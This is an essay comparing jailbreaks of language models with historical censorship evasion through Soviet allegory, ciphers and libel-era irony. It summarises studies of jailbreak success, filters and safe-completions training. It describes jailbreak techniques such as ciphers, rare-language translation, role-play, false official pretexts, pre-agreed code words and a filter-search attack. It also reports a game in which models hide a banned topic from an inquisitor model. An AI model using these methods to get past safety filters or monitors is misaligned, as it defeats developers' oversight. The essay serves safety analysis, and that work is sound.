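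### What the disguise does to the answer

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still produce a poor answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), by Souly and colleagues, scored answers for how specific and convincing they were. Many published jailbreaks scored badly because the model complied but gave a worse answer than it would have given to an ordinary question. Jailbreaks also lowered the model's scores on harmless exam questions.

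It is hard to grade answers to harmful questions, because the grader needs expert knowledge and has no correct answer to compare them with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse biology or mathematics, and they reworded arithmetic problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would find them objectionable. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that it loses:

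tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

A model that falls from 80% correct to 60% therefore has a tax of 25%. Refusals do not count, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the jailbreak obtains.

Jailbreaks varied widely in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. Showing the model many examples of answered questions reduced it only a little, while having another model repeatedly rewrite the request reduced it by up to 92%. Translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, chosen to represent common, less common and rare languages in training data, reduced accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest mathematics problems. How often a jailbreak worked did not predict how good its answers were.

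Wrong answers could look convincing. In one problem about drug shipments, the jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. It had solved the same problem correctly when the cargo was harmless.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer models, using five sets of harmless questions, mainly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with no limit on how long it could think before answering. Claude Opus 4, an older model, lost far more in Cunningham and colleagues' test of two jailbreaks.

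This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who tried three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the tax was no lower for the larger ones. The choice of jailbreaks probably explains much of the difference. None of the eight in the 2025 study was a cipher, and a stronger model's ability to decode should help most with ciphers. The method with the highest tax in that study was repeated rewriting, which can remove details that no model could restore. Zhu and colleagues tested no jailbreak that needs another model to write it.

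Jailbreaks still reduce performance on difficult work. Across all models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% of its normal level on the questions that required the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that mainly tested knowledge. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on a multi-step task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Longer disguises also tended to reduce performance more.

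Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbroken models giving answers too poor to be dangerous. That seems right, particularly as Anthropic has since released stronger models. The evidence comes only from Claude models and harmless questions, but a developer who counted on poor answers would be assuming that the next model will be no better at reading codes.

### Decoding, checking and refusing

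The same study tested how well the jailbreaks got past Anthropic's filter, which reads the request and the answer together. The researchers used 25 harmful biology requests and three protected models.

| Jailbreak | Requests that got past the filter | Normal accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 28 | Almost none | Varied |
| The most successful complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| A request with a false official pretext | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
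| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Less than 5% |

Most ciphers therefore failed, even though they would presumably have got past a list of keywords. The few that succeeded made the answers much worse. Their success rates may also be overstated, since an exchange would count as getting past the filter even if the model misunderstood the request and wrote something harmless. With only 25 requests, each one changes the rate by four percentage points.

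The most successful method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, leaves the question in plain language. A program searches for text that, placed before the question, stops the filter from flagging it. An attacker with the resources for such a search has little reason to use a cipher. No reader of the Ai Fen interview could have tested WeChat's filter so systematically, and there is no obvious lesson about this method in the history of codes.

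A developer can decode an enciphered message before filtering it. Guo and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-4o the pinyin of disguised Chinese posts. A program can easily undo standard codes, just as WeChat could have translated the Korean version back into Chinese and compared it with the original. It will have more trouble with a newly invented code, because the filter then has to follow the instructions in the message as well as the main model does, which brings back the problem of the small filter.

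Developers can avoid some of this work by checking the model's answer. If the user encodes only the request, the model may reply in plain language that any filter can read. In many cipher jailbreaks, the user therefore asks for a coded reply too, which makes the task harder for the model. *All Code, No Thought* (2025), by Guo, Sleight and Roger, found that models struggle to reason in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately. If a model works out its answer in plain language first, the developer can check that reasoning before the coded reply goes out.

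The simplest policy is to refuse whatever the filter cannot read. For ciphers this should do little harm, as few people with a harmless question need a long answer in code. Programmers do paste encoded data into chatbots, but the system could decode the standard formats and ask about the rest. Refusing rare languages would block many more harmless questions. Swahili, the rare language in the 2025 study, has tens of millions of speakers who are not disguising anything. The developer therefore has to pay for a filter that can read such languages.

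## Allegory under Soviet censorship

Unlike the coded copies of Ai Fen's interview, an allegory doesn't preserve the exact wording, but it looks like an ordinary story about something else. Russian writers called this veiled writing "Aesopian language", after the Greek storyteller whose animals stand for people. They used it under the tsars and again under the Soviet government.

Loseff (1984), in *On the Beneficence of Censorship*, dates the expression "Aesopian language" to the 1860s and repeats the usual view that the satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin brought it into use. He found the method draining and almost unseemly, but insisted that it revealed his intentions rather than obscuring them. Lenin, who had used it to get revolutionary ideas past the tsar's censors, remembered it with disgust. By 1922 his government had set up a censorship office, and writers returned to the method.

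Loseff's definition includes not just allegory but any systematic use of hints and roundabout phrases that a writer adopts because of the censor. In a 1967 poem, for example, Andrei Voznesensky called it shameful that Greece had introduced censorship and that all the newspapers looked alike. The complaint was fair to Greece, which had just come under military rule, but Soviet readers could see without being told that it also applied to their own newspapers.

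### Screens and markers

Loseff wrote such texts himself in Leningrad, which he had to leave in 1976. His theory starts from the fact that a censor looks for forbidden content and is not responsible for the quality of the writing. He divides a manuscript into content the censor allows, content the censor forbids, and "noise", flaws such as an odd word, an anachronism or a pointless digression.

Before the censor: allowed + forbidden + noise

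After the censor: allowed + noise

Censors let noise through, so a writer can get forbidden content past them by making it look like noise. A censor mistakes an out-of-place word for bad writing, while the intended reader sees it as a sign that the text has a second meaning.

Loseff calls whatever conceals the second meaning a screen and whatever points to it a marker. A single phrase can be both. Bella Akhmadulina titled a poem about a child born close to mass murder "Saint Bartholomew's Night", after the massacre of French Protestants in 1572. One reader would conclude that the poem was about French history, while another would remember that people also use the phrase for other massacres and think of Stalin's.

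His most detailed example is *The Dragon*, a play that Yevgeny Shvarts finished in 1943. A dragon has ruled a town for four hundred years and demands young women as victims. The knight Lancelot kills it and disappears, badly wounded. The mayor, who had served the dragon, then takes credit for killing it, becomes president and prepares to marry the woman Lancelot saved.

The main screen is the plot, which is as old as the myth of Perseus and Andromeda. The characters also have German names and seem to come from the Brothers Grimm, so an official in 1943 could take the dragon for Hitler. The markers are details of Soviet life that do not belong in such a story.

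| What happens | Innocent reading | What a Soviet audience could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| The Dragon enters as a man with a crew cut and a military bearing | A Nazi leader | He greets the company with a hearty phrase that only a Russian would use |
| The town has no proper weapons for Lancelot | Cowards send their champion out badly armed | He gets a stamped certificate stating that his lance is out for repair |
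| The mayor asks the absent Dragon to chair a meeting and bows to an empty chair | A frightened town flatters its ruler | Soviet meetings elected absent leaders to an "honorary presidium" |
| A special commission finds that the mayor killed the Dragon | A thief steals the hero's prize, as in many folk tales | Official histories had transferred the deeds of Trotsky and others to Stalin |

Shvarts put only two mild Soviet expressions into the first act and saved most of the parody for the last act. Loseff infers that he wanted the censor to settle into a fairy tale before the hints became obvious, and the audience to leave with the hints fresh in mind. If that was his plan, it worked only until the play's Moscow premiere in 1944. The authorities banned the play immediately afterward, and the next Soviet production was in 1962.

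### How Soviet censors read

The main censorship office, Glavlit, had to approve almost everything that appeared in print. Golovskoy (1985), in *Is There Censorship in the Soviet Union?*, cites an unofficial estimate of 70,000 censors. They worked from a secret handbook that they nicknamed the Talmud. They read each book or journal issue twice, once before printing and once afterwards to check that nobody had changed it.

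Most entries in the handbook concerned military and state secrets. A former editor of a Leningrad children's magazine writes in The New York Review of Books that separate instructions let censors stop anything ambiguous that might cause "uncontrolled associations". The state cinema committee had a list of historical subjects it wanted screenwriters to avoid, including peasant uprisings, the trial of an eighteenth-century critic of the government, and the revolutionaries of the 1860s.

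Official history celebrated all of these as forerunners of communism, but audiences took any film about resistance to a tyrant as a comment on their own rulers. Fairy tales about dragons were suspect for the same reason, as were those about foolish kings, who might stand for Khrushchev.

An official who followed such a list could reject a script because its subject might serve as an allegory, without having to work out whether the author meant it as one. But this also kept the state's own heroes off the screen. The popular director Vasily Shukshin wanted for years to make a film about Stepan Razin, who had led one of the uprisings, but Shukshin died without getting permission.

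Editors did much of the real reading before a manuscript reached the censor. The Moscow publisher Iskusstvo employed about 80 editors, according to Golovskoy, who had edited journals himself. Each handled four or five books a year, and several superiors also read every manuscript. Editors knew their subject better than the censors did and heard sooner which authors were out of favour.

Editors also had more to lose than censors. The publisher Iskusstvo once printed a cinema yearbook with articles about two films that the Communist Party's Central Committee turned out to dislike. It tore the articles out of the finished copies and severely reprimanded two of its editors. Nobody even scolded the censor who had approved the book. The Leningrad editor agrees that censors seldom interfered seriously, because experienced editors had already removed whatever might get them into trouble.

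### Did censors understand and say nothing?

People who lived under Soviet censorship sometimes claim that censors understood the allegories perfectly well and let them pass. The Leningrad editor offers *The Dragon* as an example, saying it escaped suppression because even the censors were afraid to recognise its allusions openly. An official who objected that the dragon resembled Stalin would have been making the comparison himself. Shvarts and friendly critics helped by presenting Nazi Germany as the play's target.

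The 1944 ban contradicts the simplest version of this story but not all of it, since the play passed every stage of approval before somebody stopped it. Its director, Nikolai Akimov, recalled that before the premiere officials at every level had recognised and admired it as an allegory about Hitler and the Western powers. Akimov was writing for Soviet publication and could hardly have described any other kind of allegory, so Loseff treats the memoir itself as a screen. The memoir shows that officials knew the play had a second meaning, but it is harder to say whether they also saw a third and kept quiet about it.

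Other texts seem to have passed because the censor knew too little. In the 1920s a Moscow censor made the poet Sophia Parnok change "October moon" to "December moon", because October was the month of the revolution and the poem was gloomy. Another poem in the same collection went through unchanged, though this one, based on a Greek myth, was about a monster that strangles the poet's free voice.

Arkady Belinkov did something similar on a larger scale in his book about the writer Yury Tynyanov, which was really about despotic power in general and came out in two editions. In one passage he insulted Mikhail Sholokhov, the government's favourite novelist, without naming him. He used a rare Cossack word for an officer's servant that a censor would not have found in the standard dictionaries.

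Loseff concludes that the censors missed the insult, but his evidence is that the book was published. A censor who understood the insult and sympathised with Belinkov would also have passed the book. So would one who thought that second meanings were not his job, and Loseff notes that in some periods the rules forbade censors to consider them. Neither Loseff nor Golovskoy counts how often any of this happened. It is therefore plausible that censors understood some texts, especially those whose target was dangerous to name, but nothing supports the claim that they often did.

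To avoid exposing anyone, Loseff left out writers still living in the Soviet Union unless the authorities had already unmasked them or they had repented, so his book is probably missing the most successful devices of his own time.

Only part of this applies to AI safeguards. A filter faces no risk in reporting that a story stands for something dangerous, so fear of naming the target cannot protect a jailbreak. But a jailbreak can still get past a filter that cannot interpret it. Belinkov's rare word is much like a code that a small filter cannot read.

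### Strauss and the risk of reading too much

The philosopher Leo Strauss gave the best-known general account of such writing in his 1941 essay *Persecution and the Art of Writing*. He argued that persecution cannot stop people from publishing unorthodox views if they write between the lines.

Strauss imagined a historian in a totalitarian country who doubts the official doctrine. The historian publishes an attack on the liberal view, which requires describing that view. Most of the book is dull, but the description is lively enough to catch the attention of a thoughtful young reader. Strauss believed that many earlier philosophers, including Maimonides and Spinoza, had hidden their real opinions in similar ways. He also thought that a master writer's obvious blunders were probably deliberate, which is close to Loseff's idea of a message disguised as noise.

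A Soviet editor could cut a passage without proving that its ambiguity was intentional, and a company can set its filter to block a request on suspicion alone. Strauss thought a careful writer would usually defeat a censor because the censor has to prove intent, which may be true in a courtroom.

Critics object that this way of reading can find a hidden meaning anywhere. If a conventional passage may hide the author's real view and a clumsy one may signal it, no passage counts as evidence that the author meant what he wrote. Strauss saw this danger and insisted that interpreters begin with an exact reading of the explicit statements, and read between the lines only where this makes their understanding more exact. His rules exclude careless guesses, but two careful readers can follow them and still disagree. Scholars have even disagreed about whether Strauss hid a message in his own books.

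Loseff runs into the same problem with *Batum*, a play about the young Stalin that Mikhail Bulgakov wrote for Stalin's sixtieth birthday in 1939. On the surface the play is pure praise, but Loseff reads it as mockery, partly because a stage direction requires a police chief to turn white, which no actor can do at will. Loseff thinks Bulgakov had too much experience in the theatre to write that by accident. But Bulgakov was writing under great pressure in a genre that did not suit him, which would explain a clumsy play just as well. Loseff himself allows that Bulgakov may have mocked Stalin unwittingly. If so, the markers reflect how Loseff reads much more than what Bulgakov intended.

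A censor who reads this way produces false positives. Loseff opens his book with a joke from Gogol's story "The Nose", in which a newspaper clerk has become wary of harmless-looking announcements because the previous week he accepted one about a runaway black poodle, and the poodle turned out to stand for the treasurer of some institution.

### Testing how models read allegory

The April 2026 study by Ahuja and colleagues at Google DeepMind helps quantify some of this. Besides the censorship game, it includes a separate test of how well models recognise historical allegories.

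For that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 270 fantasy and science fiction stories about 27 real events without naming them. In one story, a council rules that a matriarch's long reign is illegitimate. She responds by lowering a magic veil over the country, and her son, who holds no office, has people forcibly "soul-bound" and old districts torn down. Only readers who know about the Emergency that Indira Gandhi declared in India in 1975 will recognise the jailed opponents, the forced sterilisations and the slum clearances.

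The researchers asked other models to interpret the stories in the role of a literary critic, an ordinary reader or a historian. Only the historian's instructions mentioned a possible historical event. In some versions the researchers also gave the model a name for the author or for itself, chosen to suit the culture where the event took place.

| Role and information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
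| Critic, no name | 26% | 62% |
| Ordinary reader, no name | 26% | 45% |
| Ordinary reader, author's name | 32% | 57% |
| Historian, no name | 63% | 93% |
| Historian, author's name | 72% | 96% |
| Historian, reader's name | 73% | 95% |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model what to look for. The names helped less, although an Indian name strongly suggests an Indian event. The stories contained enough information to identify the events. When GPT-5 was given the right event and a plausible wrong one, it chose correctly for 99% of the stories.

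These allegories were easy, because the researchers told the writing model to plant clues and say they were not aiming for subtlety. A play like *The Dragon*, which readily suggests the wrong subject, should be harder. Still, the result suggests that a filter may miss a hidden subject because nobody told it to look for one, even when it has the knowledge to recognize it.

### The censorship game in detail

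In the censorship game, an author succeeds when the critic finds the banned topic in a story and the inquisitor does not. Each model played 20 games of up to ten stories. The researchers also ran a loyal author, a copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro instructed to write only propaganda. The table gives averages per game.

| Author | Successes | Stories both readers took as loyal | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.20 | 5.15 | 0.85 |
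| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.30 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.20 | 5.70 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.90 |
| Loyal author | 0.40 | 8.35 | 0.30 |

GPT-5 wrote many conformist stories, apparently to win the inquisitor's trust. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually too explicit and nearly always "died" before the end. When GPT-5 succeeded, it had stopped writing stories and started writing things like neutral official manuals. The inquisitor found these harmless, but the critic read them as parody. In one case, the critic said the author was describing what it was like to be forced to write sterile manuals.

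The critic's interpretation was ingenious, but a critic determined to find a protest could probably find one in any manual. The loyal author's results give some idea of how often this happens. It had nothing to hide, but it scored a "success" in two games out of five on average because the critic saw the banned topic in its propaganda. GPT-5 scored well above that level, while Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded it by less than half a story per game.

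GPT-5 averaged 3.67 successes when the inquisitor's file listed it as loyal and none when the file listed it as disloyal, though the averages imply only about eight disloyal games. In those games the inquisitor and the critic still disagreed about a third of the stories, but never to the author's advantage. The inquisitor seems to have been condemning stories that the critic considered innocent.

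The file also affected the loyal author's results. Both readers accepted an average of 9.6 of its ten stories when it had a loyal file, but 6.5 when it had a disloyal one, even though it was still writing propaganda. Suspicion made the inquisitor harder to fool, but also more likely to reject stories by innocent authors.

The study used two more games to test whether models can aim a message at one listener and not another. In the first, a player describes a picture so that some, but not all, of the other players can pick it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro won most often, but 59% of its clues were obvious to everyone. The strongest models gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues when they knew that one other player had read the same stories. GPT-5 alluded to those stories in 93% of its clues when the researchers told it about the shared reading, but in only 20% when it had to infer this. In the second game,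 players had to lead their partner closer to a point on a scale than the opposing team got. They succeeded about a third of the time.

Soviet writers knew without being told what their readers knew, because they had lived through the same events. The models lacked that advantage, and no human players took part for comparison. Newer models are presumably better at both writing and decoding allegories, so the change could have favored either the author or the inquisitor.

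### Fiction, role-play and metaphor in jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks ask for a story in which a character explains something the model would normally refuse to explain. Role-play jailbreaks ask the model to speak as the character, often one who supposedly has no rules. Others use a harmless subject as a metaphor for a harmful one. The comparison with Aesopian language is an inference, and for fiction and role-play it is looser than it first appears.

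Shvarts never mentions Stalin, but a user who asks for a scene in which a poisoner explains his methods has already named the subject. The story gives the model a reason to answer without hiding what the user wants. It is less like the dragon than like the official explanation that the dragon was Hitler, which gave everyone involved an excuse to approve the play. The request is a clear case of Wei and colleagues' competing objectives, since a plausible poisoner would know the answer, and writing him well conflicts with withholding it.

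Metaphor is closer to real allegory because the words themselves are harmless, and the model must work out what they stand for. As with the historical allegories, it may not do so unless something prompts it to look for a hidden meaning. But a model that misses the hidden subject will write about the harmless one, which is no use to the user. As with homophones, the jailbreak works only if the model understands the disguised request and answers it anyway.

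### What an allegory can carry

Loseff ends his book by asking why anyone bothered with Aesopian language, since its readers already knew the hidden message. In 1906, for example, a satirical magazine printed a fable about a pig that gets into the oats until a peasant drives it out with a club. Readers enjoyed the joke if they had heard that the interior minister was involved in illegal oat deals and that the tsar had written "Remove the swine" on the report, but other readers could not learn about the scandal from the fable.

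Loseff argues that readers' pleasure came from seeing the writer outwit the state. Allegory could also give people a shared way to express contempt, or assure them that others felt as they did. They got actual news from rumours and foreign radio.

Private conversations could be more specific. Loseff describes how one friend might offer another a copy of Solzhenitsyn's banned *The Gulag Archipelago* over the telephone by mentioning a Gorky story, "Old Man Arkhip and Lyonka", whose Russian title sounds a little like that of the banned book. The hint was enough to arrange the exchange because both friends already knew the book existed, but nobody could have dictated its contents this way.

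Like the reader who has never heard about the minister, a jailbreaker who wants technical instructions doesn't already know the facts, so an answer that only alludes to them is useless to him. If a character in a story mixes "the two silver waters" until "the moon turns red", the user still doesn't know the substances, quantities or temperatures. The story is useful only if the model states these plainly, and then an output filter can detect them too.

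An allegory can carry exact information if the user and the model establish in advance what each innocent term stands for, which makes the story a code. This technique led Anthropic to check answers together with requests.

Reading the two together also has a drawback, because the filter then reads the user's pretext too. That may be why the false official pretext in Zhu and colleagues' test so often got past Anthropic's filter. A fictional frame might have the same effect, since it also states its subject openly and invents only the circumstances, but the experiment does not establish that.

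Developers could therefore check each answer twice, once with the conversation and once alone. The first check should catch substitute words agreed on earlier in the conversation, and the second would exclude any story about why the user needs the information. The second would also wrongly flag some answers that professionals need but that look alarming out of context. This should affect novelists less, because a thriller needs a frightening poisoner but seldom a working recipe, so the model can write the scene and leave the procedure vague.

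The leading models probably resist stock stories fairly well by now. FAR.AI failed to find a reusable jailbreak for two of them, and a story that users could fill in with one request after another would have counted as one. A story written for a single request might still work, and weaker models may accept much cruder stories. Another reason for caution is Karne's finding that indirect wording can be enough even without fiction.

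The limit on content doesn't protect against harmful attitudes. A fable can present an ethnic group as vermin without giving quantities or temperatures, and readers who share the prejudice will understand it at once. Ahuja and colleagues warn that hidden meanings could help messages evade output filters, and they advise developers not to train models to write them. A filter could check every story for what it might stand for, as the historian's instructions did. Developers would also need to test that filter on innocent stories, because the suspicious inquisitor found forbidden meanings even in propaganda for its own side.

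## Irony and blanked names in English libel courts

In 1706 the English government sent Joseph Browne to Newgate prison over a sheet of verse satirizing William Cowper, the Lord Keeper and one of the kingdom's highest judges. The sheet had a very respectful title, *The country parson's honest advice to that judicious lawyer, and worthy minister of state, my Lord Keeper*. Browne then wrote to one of the queen's ministers with his own interpretation of the poem. The printed version of his letter, *A letter to the Right Honourable Mr. Secretary Harley* (1706), includes a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to Browne.

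Irony, unlike allegory, identifies its subject openly but disguises the writer's opinion. A writer accused of mocking a lawyer by calling him judicious can therefore always reply that the word is a compliment.

The licensing act had lapsed in 1695, so the government could no longer stop such a poem from appearing. It could only prosecute afterwards, usually for seditious libel, the crime of publishing something that brought the government into contempt. A convicted writer might have to stand in the pillory, a wooden frame that held his head and hands while the crowd threw filth at him. *Libel and Lampoon* (Bricker, 2022) connects this change in the law with the style of eighteenth-century satire. Writers used irony, allegory and roundabout phrases to make a text hard to prosecute, and booksellers had their own ways of hiding who had produced it.

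Many writers also left letters out of names. "K–g" stood for the king, and "H–n" for Hanoverian, after the German family that took the throne in 1714. Readers easily filled the gaps. Henry Fielding mocked the habit by doing the same to harmless words such as "statute", according to the London Review of Books' review of *Poetics of the Pillory*, Thomas Keymer's history of seditious libel.

A gap was useful because a libel had to be about somebody. In *The Trial of John Peter Zenger*, a New York case of 1735 that turned on English law, a defence lawyer argued that a libel must point to particular people so clearly that no doubt remains about who they are. A missing name let the defence claim some doubt, but this was a thin excuse when only one name fitted. John Shebbeare printed "Hanoverian" with a gap in a pamphlet of 1757 and went to the pillory anyway. (A friendly official let him stand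 behind the frame, and his footman held an umbrella over him.)

Browne's accusers needed his words to be ironic, but irony could also be a defense. In 1713 Daniel Defoe published three pamphlets in the voice of a supporter of the exiled Stuarts, arguing that they should have the throne back. The authorities took the pamphlets for treason. Defoe petitioned the queen, explaining that an ironic author does not mean what the text appears to say, and he escaped punishment.

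### From the mildest meaning to the ordinary one

English courts once applied a rule called *mitior sensus*, "the milder sense", under which judges looked for an innocent meaning in an alleged slander and adopted it if they found one. Duncan gives examples in *Eckart v. Wilson* (1823), a Pennsylvania judgment that makes fun of the old English cases. Saying that a man had killed someone was not slander, because he might have done it as a hangman, in battle or with medicine. Calling someone a "coiner of gold" was not slander either, because he might work at the mint. It was also not slander to say that someone had forged your father's will, because a forged will would not be your father's.

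According to another Pennsylvania judgment, *Hays v. Brierly* (1835), the rule arose because vexatious slander suits had become so common that the judges felt bound to discourage them. Love of free speech had little to do with it. The rule applied to private lawsuits, so it protected satirists better against the people they insulted than against the Crown. Still, defence lawyers presumably learned from it to look for an innocent meaning in any text.

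By the time Browne went to prison, the rule was already in decline. Duncan cites a decision from the same reign in which the whole court held that precedents about words carried less weight than other precedents, because usage changes from one age to the next. In another case, a man was allegedly slandered by the claim that he had confessed to robbing "the Hockley butcher". The defence objected that there might be no such butcher. Chief Justice Holt rejected the objection because inventing the victim would only make the lie worse. Later in the century, Lord Mansfield held that courts should give defamatory words their common meaning.

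*Every Common Reader* (2025), a study of satire and libel law from about 1670 to 1730, treats the change partly as a response to satire. As writers became more ambiguous, courts refined supposedly objective standards for how jurors should read. These standards gave jurors less freedom to interpret a text and saved the Crown from arguing over fine points of language.

William Hawkins, whose treatise on criminal law both sides quoted at Zenger's trial, wrote that a scoffing, ironic attack was as much a libel as a direct one. One of his examples is a text that recommends great men as models but picks the wrong qualities to praise, such as the courage of a statesman who is no soldier or the learning of a general who is no scholar. Hawkins names no author, but Browne's poem may well have suggested the example.

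At the trial, the attorney general read this passage aloud as part of his definition of libel. Zenger's lawyer, Andrew Hamilton, asked how anyone could know whether a man who called someone worthy and honest was being ironic or meant it. He answered from the same passage that the only rule was how people understood the words. The chief justice agreed: "All words are libellous, or not, as they are understood." Hamilton then argued that the jury's understanding was the one that counted, and the chief justice replied that jurors could leave that question to the court.

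The jury acquitted Zenger, whose articles were not ironic. In England, judges went on telling juries to decide only whether the accused had written, printed or published the text. A critic complained in *Criminal Libel and the Duty of Juries* that under this rule the press would have only as much freedom as the judges thought proper. In 1792 Parliament let juries decide the whole question.

English civil courts still judge libel by how an ordinary reader would understand the words. *Economical with the Truth*, an article on the language of libel cases, quotes a description of this reader as worldly and alert to tone, someone who "knows all about irony". Under this standard, people who meant no harm can also be liable. In *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (House of Lords, 1909), a newspaper had to pay damages to a man who shared a name with a character in one of its humorous articles. The writer said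 he had invented the character, but people who knew the man had thought the article was about him.

### What the prosecutor had to spell out

Even when courts read words as the public did, writers could still evade libel law, because a prosecutor had to write the hidden meaning into the formal charge. In *State v. Neese* (1818), a North Carolina court explained that if a libel worked by allusion or irony, the indictment had to state what readers understood and connect it to the text with explanatory notes called innuendoes. The indictment had to do this even if everyone understood the text the same way.

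To charge a writer with calling the king a tyrant in a fable, the king's own lawyers had to state in writing that the tyrant was the king, which could be embarrassing. In 1731 Nicholas Fazakerley defended a newspaper letter about the underhand dealings of "certain Ministers" by asking why the prosecution took the phrase to mean Robert Walpole, the prime minister. In 1793 Daniel Isaac Eaton published a fable about a greedy gamecock with a crown-like comb, which the narrator beheads for tyranny. Eaton's lawyer asked why a bloodthirsty bird must mean the mild and merciful George III.

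A jury convicted the newspaper's printer, but another jury acquitted Eaton. Eaton's trial took place after the 1792 reform, which may explain part of the difference.

Satirists learned that the more outrageous the behaviour they described, the less a royal lawyer wanted to say that it reminded him of the king. Jonathan Swift wrote of monsters on every throne in Europe and added, "I mean all kings except our own". In 1739 Samuel Johnson published a prophecy against the government with notes by an invented loyal scholar, who keeps arriving at treasonous interpretations and recoiling from them. Johnson still went into hiding to avoid arrest.

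Bricker (2018) argues in *After the Golden Age* that satire moved into visual media, above all caricature, after the middle of the century, and links the move to libel. Hawkins had counted pictures as libels too, but it must have been harder to describe a drawing in the exact words an indictment required.

Even a successful prosecution could backfire, because a libel conviction was excellent advertising. Authors reissued their condemned books with pictures of themselves in the pillory. When Eaton was finally pilloried in 1812, thousands of people applauded him.

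### Irony in requests to AI models

Most of these advantages disappear when the censor is a model or a filter. It can refuse a request because the request looks doubtful, without accusing the user of anything or persuading twelve jurors. A mistaken refusal wastes the user's time, while a mistaken conviction could send a writer to Newgate prison. If irony protected English satirists mainly because of what prosecutors had to prove, irony alone should be a weak jailbreak.

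Irony is also unsuited to jailbreaking because it reverses an opinion but does not hide or convey a procedure. A user who mockingly asks for the opposite of what he wants still has to name the dangerous subject, and sarcastic instructions are useful to him only if they are correct.

There is little direct evidence for or against this prediction. Studies of sarcasm mostly ask models to label remarks. *Sarc7* (2025) introduced a test covering seven types of sarcasm and describes language models as generally bad at both recognising and producing it. A survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), concludes that making models larger does not guarantee that they understand what a speaker means, particularly when the sarcasm depends on culture or context. One benchmark in the survey found that models handled sarcasm worse in varieties of English such as Indian English.

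Newer models have probably improved at recognizing sarcasm. But even a model that misses the irony will usually read a request literally, and safety training best covers plainly worded requests for something dangerous. So a model's poor understanding of sarcasm doesn't show that sarcasm works as a jailbreak.

The weakness matters more when the harm lies in an opinion. People who approve of a massacre can share mock praise of it and say they were joking. A filter that misreads irony may let this through, or it may block a satirist who, like Defoe, imitates his enemies. The libel courts' solution would be to ask how an ordinary reader would understand the text. A chatbot can try this, but its input seldom shows who will read the answer or whether they will also see the question.

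### Requests that fit two purposes

A closer counterpart to deniability is the "dual-use" request, which both honest and dishonest people make. Someone who asks how to get back into a locked account may own it or may be trying to steal it, and many questions about biology and computer security are similarly ambiguous. A user with a bad purpose doesn't need to disguise such a request, because an innocent reading is already likely.

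In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, a model trained either to help fully or to refuse, two versions of a question about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more like a plan. In effect, o3 was giving doubtful words their milder sense. Karne found the same sensitivity to wording in Gemma 4.

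Some users go further and claim a good purpose, such as coursework or security research. Yuan and colleagues describe jailbreakers using these pretexts to move a conversation from general discussion to practical detail, but do not measure how often this works. The most relevant evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues' test, in which a false official pretext often got past Anthropic's filter and did little damage to the answers. They tested only one such pretext, but claiming a good purpose probably works far better as a jailbreak than irony does.

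### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI responded by relying less on guesses about what the user intends. Its test used to be whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves commonly work but may not give practical guidance. OpenAI calls the method "safe-completions" and used it to train GPT-5.

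Training has two stages. In the first, a model reads each request together with the written safety policy for the request's subject and reasons about the policy. It chooses one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that includes an explanation and suggests alternatives. Another model removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples, leaving the policy out of the request so that the model learns to recall it unprompted.

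In the second stage, the model practises on further requests, and grading models score each answer for helpfulness and safety on scales from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed answer to a doubtful request scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it is unhelpful. Offering useful alternatives also raises the helpfulness score, so the model can still earn more reward when it cannot do what the user asked.

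OpenAI tested the method by comparing two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other respects too. The researchers automatically graded answers to about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. They also had people compare answers to 2,000 requests chosen to test illicit behaviour. These reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgment.

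| Human reviewers' verdict | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, controlled experiment | 87% | 90% |
| More helpful answer, controlled experiment | 30% | 53% |
| Safe answers, o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful answer, o3 and GPT-5 | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures add up to less than 100% because reviewers could declare a tie. The gain in safety is modest, and Yuan and colleagues describe the two versions in the controlled experiment as equally safe on this measure. The automatic graders found that the new method made the smaller model safer on dual-use requests, as the theory predicts, but did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing.

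The remaining mistakes also became less serious. On 620 biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model that has learned to leave out operational detail tends to leave some of it out even when it misjudges a request.

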